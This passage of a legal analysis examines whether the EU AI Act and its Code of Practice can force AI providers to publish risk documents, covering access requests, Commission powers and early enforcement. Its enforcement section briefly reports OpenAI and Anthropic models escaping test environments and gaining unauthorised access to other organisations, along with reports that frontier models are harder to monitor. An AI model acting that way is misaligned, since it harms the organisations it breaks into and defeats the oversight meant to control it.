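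A requester could reply that Model Reports are not evidence from an investigation. Signatories send them routinely, much as a drug company submits its studies before a medicine goes on sale. That makes the medicines cases a closer match, at least until the Commission opens an investigation into the model. But the Court in *PTC Therapeutics* only allowed the medicines agency to do without a presumption of confidentiality, so the ruling does not stop other institutions from using one.

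The requester can also cite Measure 10.2, since a company that has committed to publishing summaries where necessary cannot plausibly say that everything in the full document is secret. The requester can also point to information the company has already published. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudsman regrets Commission approach to access to documents request* describes a dispute over documents from Thorn, which makes tools for detecting child sexual abuse material. The Ombudsman criticised the Commission for citing commercial interests when much of the information was general or already published by Thorn.

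The Commission would probably refuse a request for a Model Report at first. If a court made it examine the report individually, the requester might get general descriptions of the tests and safeguards, but would be very unlikely to get the security arrangements, sample outputs from weapons tests or development plans. A request for a Framework would have a better chance, because a Framework describes general policy and many companies already publish something similar.

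Business information can also stop being secret over time. In *Baumeister* (2018), a case about a financial regulator's files, the Court of Justice held that this normally happens after five years unless the owner shows that the information still matters commercially. But five years is a long time for an AI model, and Article 78(2) requires authorities to delete data they no longer need, so the Commission might not have the document by the time it stopped being secret.

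None of this would require the company to publish anything. Regulation 1049/2001 binds the institutions that hold documents, so a successful request would require only the Commission to release its copy. A provider that had not published the same report on its website would not have broken the AI Act.

### The Ombudswoman's decision on energy data

Anjinho closed an inquiry about general-purpose AI models on 8 October 2026. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, had complained about information that the Code allows companies not to record, not about a refused request for documents.

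Annex XI of the Act requires providers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption. Providers that do not know it may base the figure on the computing resources they used. However, the Green Software Foundation points out that the Code has an exemption for providers that lack "critical information from compute or hardware provider". *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports Lagodinsky's argument that this exemption violates the Act's binding text and makes its transparency obligations unenforceable.

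The Commission answered that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate, and that amending the Code was not its role. The inquiry began on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. Anjinho asked the Commission to address the energy complaint and explain why it thought it could not assess individual parts of the Code, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. She also asked how it would decide whether to approve the Code formally and give it general validity across the EU, a step that the Digital Omnibus has since made unnecessary.

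The European Ombudsman only encouraged the Commission to meet the Act's aims on energy data (*Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). Even if the Commission met those aims in full, the figures would go into technical documentation for the authorities, and Article 53 would still give the public no right to them.

Lagodinsky could compare the Code's exemption with a specific requirement in Annex XI. Someone who complained that Measure 10.2 lets companies publish too little of their risk documents could not make a similar comparison, because Article 55 contains no publication requirement.

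Energy data also has an advantage in access requests because it is environmental information. Stanciuc (2026), in *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use*, reports that the newsroom Lighthouse Reports has filed a complaint under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on environmental information, about EU secrecy rules for individual data centres. The EU regulation that implements the treaty presumes an overriding public interest in disclosing information about emissions into the environment, even against a company's commercial interests. Whether energy use counts as an emission is debatable, but a requester can argue that it does. Someone requesting a company's findings on cyberattacks cannot rely on that presumption and would have to prove the public interest in that particular document.

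## Whether the Code's publication commitment can be enforced

Signatories of the Code promised in Measure 10.2 to publish summaries where necessary, but the Commission can fine a provider only for breaching the Act or failing to cooperate with its supervision. Whether a signatory breaches the Act by failing to publish a necessary summary depends on how the Act connects the Code to Article 55.

### What signing does in law

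Article 55(2) lets signatories use the Code to demonstrate compliance, while other providers must do so by other means. Both groups have the same duties, so signing changes only how a company proves that it has met them.

In its Q&A on the Code, the European Commission promises signatories a simpler process, in which enforcement focuses on whether they adhere to the Code. Under its July 2025 guidelines, it may also treat commitments under a code as a mitigating factor when setting a fine. Adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, however, so a company could follow every measure and still breach Article 55. It could also miss a measure and still comply if it dealt with the risk another way.

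Providers may rely on a code only until the EU publishes a harmonised standard for the same duties. If that standard did not require publication, a company could follow it instead and leave the Code, including the commitment to publish. This is unlikely to happen soon, because the Commission has not yet requested such a standard.

### Adequacy, approval and common rules

The Commission and the AI Board found the Code adequate in August 2025, meaning they think a provider can use it to demonstrate compliance with Articles 53 and 55. The finding does not certify that any particular company complies, and it does not bind companies that have not signed.

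Under the original Article 56(6), the Commission could also approve a code by implementing act, a binding measure that it adopts under powers in an existing law, and give the code "general validity within the Union". The Commission appears never to have used this power before the European Union's Digital Omnibus deleted it in July 2026.

Approval would probably have done little to make companies publish their documents. Under the EU's data protection law, the Commission can also give codes of conduct general validity, but joining them remains voluntary. Article 55(2) would still have let companies comply by other means, and Measure 10.2's condition on publication would still have applied.

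The deletion left a loose end, because Article 55(2) still refers to providers that do not adhere to an "approved" code. Read literally, this could require every signatory to prove compliance by other means, since the Commission can no longer approve a code. Recital 41 of the Omnibus points the other way: providers should be able to rely on codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate. (The recital cites Article 54(2), which is about authorised representatives, but it evidently means Article 55(2).)

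Article 56(9) is potentially more powerful because it lets the Commission adopt common rules that would bind every provider. The Commission may do so only if a code could not be finalised by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. Neither has happened, but the Commission must keep monitoring whether the Code achieves its objectives, so a later finding of inadequacy could still allow it to adopt such rules.

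Common rules could turn Measure 10.2 into a legal duty, but they would have to implement Articles 53 and 55 and, under *Parliament v Commission*, could not supplement them. A rule requiring providers to publish information when they cannot otherwise mitigate a risk would have a good chance of surviving a challenge, but one requiring every provider to publish its Framework would look much more like a new duty. The Commission would also find it awkward to call the Code inadequate for lacking a firmer publication rule, because in July 2025 it reportedly took the view that public transparency had no legal basis in the Act.

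### Who has signed

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories to the Code: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI, IBM, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, WRITER, ServiceNow, Fastweb, Pleias, Dweve, LINAGORA, Almawave, Open Hippo, Bria AI, Domyn and AI Studio Delta. Measure 10.2 applies only to signatories with a systemic-risk model, probably a minority of them.

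xAI still adhered only to the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Its publication commitment is the same as Google's or OpenAI's, because Measure 10.2 is in the chapter it signed.

Meta, which refused to sign in July 2025, and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek were still absent from the list. If any of these companies places a model with systemic risk on the EU market, Article 55 applies to it in full, but Measure 10.2 does not.

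The signatories also belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that is meant to help them apply the Code consistently. The taskforce could agree on when a summary is normally "necessary". This might lead companies to publish more than a fine would, because they currently have to interpret the word for themselves.

### A signatory that publishes nothing

The signatory from the earlier example, whose new model can find and exploit flaws in widely used server software, sends its full Model Report to the AI Office and publishes nothing. If it can show that a summary was not necessary, it has kept to the Code, so there is nothing to enforce.

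If the AI Office instead concludes that a summary was necessary, it still cannot fine the company simply for breaching Measure 10.2. Article 101 covers intentional or negligent infringements of the Act's "relevant provisions", and the Code is not part of the Act. The Commission would have to show that the company breached Article 55(1)(b) by failing to assess or mitigate a systemic risk.

If only a public warning could have protected the people who run those servers, and the company gave none, it failed both to publish and to mitigate the risk. The necessity condition thus ties the commitment to a duty that the Commission can enforce with fines.

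The broad reading of "necessary", under which a summary is a normal part of managing a risky new model, calls for the most publication but is also the hardest to enforce. It ties the commitment less closely to Article 55. A company could break its commitment by not publishing a summary even though its tests were thorough and its safeguards worked, and the Commission would then struggle to show a breach of Article 55.

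The Commission's statements on this are slightly ambiguous. Its Q&A told signatories that if they did not implement every commitment immediately, the AI Office would not, during the first year, treat them as having broken the Code or "reproach them for violating the AI Act". This could imply that after 2 August 2026 an unfulfilled commitment may itself count as a violation of the Act. But the Commission also says that from that date it will enforce "all obligations" of providers with fines, and elsewhere in the same Q&A it says the Code "does not impose obligations". The better reading is that the AI Office was promising to be lenient for the first year, and that this did not change what counts as a breach.

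More likely, the company would lose some of the benefits of signing. The AI Office could stop accepting the company's adherence to the Code as evidence on this point and ask how else it had dealt with the risk. The Act has no procedure for expelling a signatory, and it does not specify whether breaking one measure affects a company's reliance on the others. It would be reasonable to limit the loss to the risk in question, at least for a first failure. If the Commission later fined the company for something else, Article 101 would require it to take the company's commitments under the Code into account, but a broken commitment would do little to reduce the fine.

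The company would face a clearer legal risk if it misled the regulator. Suppose it told the AI Office, in reply to a formal request, that its model was "similarly safe or safer" and therefore exempt from publication, while its own tests showed otherwise. Article 101 makes supplying incorrect or misleading information a separate ground for a fine, whether or not the Act requires publication.

Consumer law is another, less certain route. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a trader that breaks a code of conduct it has advertised as binding can be found to have misled consumers. The commitment must be firm and verifiable, and the breach must be likely to affect consumers' decisions. A national consumer authority could try to use this rule against a company that cited the Code when promoting its chatbot. But a promise to publish "if and insofar as necessary" is not very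 firm, and few people choose a chatbot because its developer publishes risk summaries.

### A company that has not signed

If Meta released a model with the same hacking abilities and published nothing, the Commission could not accuse it of breaking a promise under the Code, but it could ask how Meta meets Article 55. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that non-signatories compare their own measures with those in the Code (a gap analysis). It also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

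A missing public summary would show up in that comparison. Meta could answer that it had warned the affected software maintainers privately and given outside researchers confidential access. It could add that Article 55 does not mention publication. The Commission would then have to find fault with the risk work itself, as it would with a signatory.

Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, thinks the AI Office's first requests show that it expects companies to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". That would make the Code a benchmark in practice, even for companies that haven't signed it. Legally, however, those companies have to comply with Articles 53 and 55, and they can do so without matching the Code measure by measure.

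Signatories and non-signatories therefore face almost the same risk of a fine for failing to publish. The main difference is that signatories have accepted a Code that classes publication as a way of mitigating risk. Meta has not signed the Code, so it can more easily argue that publishing is unrelated to Article 55.

### Whether the Commission could order publication

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) summarises the Commission's powers over model providers as evaluating models, restricting access to them and imposing fines. It was published the day after those powers took effect. The Digital Omnibus did not change the articles that contain them.

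| Provision | Power | Possible use for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Request documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance | Obtain the risk documents and the company's reasons for not publishing, but only for the Commission |
| Article 92 | Evaluate a model if the information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks | Check a claim that a model adds no risk |
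| Article 93(1)(a) | Request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 | Require publication of the training summary, but not of risk documents |
| Article 93(1)(b) | Request mitigation measures if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk | Require a warning, or perhaps a summary, about that risk |
| Article 93(1)(c) | Request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Put pressure on the provider to offer more openness |
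| Article 93(3) | Make a provider's offer of mitigation measures binding | Turn an offer to publish into a legal commitment |
| Article 101 | Fine up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Punish a provider that ignores a valid request |

Under Article 93(1)(a), the Commission can ask a provider to publish an overdue training summary, because Article 53 requires one. Article 93(1)(a) does not mention Article 55, so for systemic risks the Commission must use Article 93(1)(b), which requires it to first evaluate the model and find serious grounds for concern.

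*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for that evaluation, allows the Commission to demand the model's weights, its source code, and as much access as the provider's own employees have. The Commission may also make the provider switch off logging so that the provider cannot see what the evaluators do. This would be a good way to test whether a model is as safe as its reference model, but it is a lot of work if the only question is whether the provider must publish a summary on its website.

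If the evaluation did raise serious concern, the Commission could argue that publishing information is a "mitigation measure". The argument is sound where other people must act on the information, as with the server flaws. The request would still have to be "necessary and appropriate". The company could reply that a private warning to the software's maintainers would work better, because a public one might alert attackers before anyone had fixed the flaws. The Commission could more easily justify publication once a fix was available, or if too many people were exposed to contact individually.

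An order to publish a whole Framework would be hard to justify under Article 93(1)(b), because that power is for addressing a specific danger that an evaluation has found, while a Framework describes how a company manages risk in general. The power plausibly extends only about as far as an order to publish the findings and safeguards for one risk.

Such an order would largely answer the objection that penalties need a clear legal basis, because the company would know exactly what to publish and by when. Ignoring a measure requested under Article 93 is a separate ground for a fine. The company could still ask the EU courts to annul the request if it exceeded the Commission's powers.

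Negotiation is more promising. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. A company that feared losing access to the EU market might offer to publish a summary of a particular risk and the safeguards against it, and the Commission could make that offer binding. The company's commitment and the Commission's decision would then create a legal duty to publish, however Article 55 is interpreted.

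It is less clear what would happen if the company broke that commitment. For AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, the Digital Omnibus expressly allows fines for breaking binding commitments. Article 101 has no such wording for models. The Commission can reopen a case under its procedural rules if a provider breaks a binding commitment, and it could then fine the provider for the underlying breach if it proved one.

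The Commission may also order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It can do so only if there is a risk of serious damage and a *prima facie* (apparent) infringement of the Act. Failing to publish a summary would rarely meet either condition.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, but for continuing conduct that period starts only when the conduct ends. If failing to publish breached the Act in a particular case, the period would probably not start while the failure continued. Before imposing a fine, the Commission would send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages.

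### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's first formal requests, sent on 24 August 2026, had the title "Simple request for information". Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the contents in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She did not name the companies. The Commission wanted to know:

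- how they protect their models from theft, whether by people or by AI;
- how much access they give outside evaluators;
- how they deal with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

The only publication requirement Virkkunen mentioned was the summary of training data. The Commission contacted developers that had not published this summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright, and it asked more than 30 companies about copyright compliance. Nothing in her account suggests that it asked signatories whether they had published summaries of their Frameworks or Model Reports. The full questionnaires could contain such a question, but it was not among the priorities she mentioned.

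The next requests followed two incidents from the summer, in which OpenAI and Anthropic models escaped their test environments. OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports, citing Euronews, that the AI Office sent the requests because it found that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient. Article 91 allows the AI Office to request the missing information itself, as it did here.

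By late November the Commission had sent both companies more questions. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. A public summary could cover much of this, but the Commission was again collecting the answers for itself.

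Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The suspected failure is in risk assessment during internal research, not in publication.

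Even that case is difficult, because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the law covers models that escape during testing. The exemption also limits what Measure 10.2 could reveal. A company summarises its Model Reports, which it only has to give the AI Office by the time a model goes on the market, so the measure may not reveal an accident with an unreleased model.

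The draft procedural rules of October 2026 will not change this. Rijo explains that they cover AI systems under the AI Office's direct supervision, such as a chatbot built by the company that made the underlying model. Model providers fall under the rules the Commission adopted in July, which entered into force on 10 August according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Both sets of rules deal with access to the Commission's file, business secrets and time limits for fines, and neither requires a provider to publish anything.

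Outsiders can try to raise the issue of publication through complaints. 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes three new channels: a complaint tool for the public, one for companies that build on a model, and a confidential one for whistleblowers. Under the July rules, a company that builds on the model can comment before the Commission closes a case started by its complaint. Members of the public don't have this right, so a researcher who complained about a missing summary could not insist on being heard.

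Campaigners have also concentrated on issues other than publication. The Future Society, which had defended public transparency in July 2025, joined an open letter in November 2026 calling for full enforcement of the Act and the Code. According to Uuk's summary, the signatories want the Commission to use all its powers, up to fines and removal from the market, and to gain the ability to verify what companies tell it. Uuk does not mention publication in the summary.

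Limited staff may help explain the Commission's priorities. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people, while the Code's drafters had asked for 100. With models breaking into other organisations' computers, a team of that size can reasonably put security ahead of unpublished summaries. But if nobody checks the commitment, companies have little reason to read "necessary" broadly.

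The Digital Services Act will require OpenAI to publish some of its risk documents anyway. Uuk also reports that the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, so that law's duty to publish risk assessment and audit reports now covers it. If OpenAI does not publish them, the Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.
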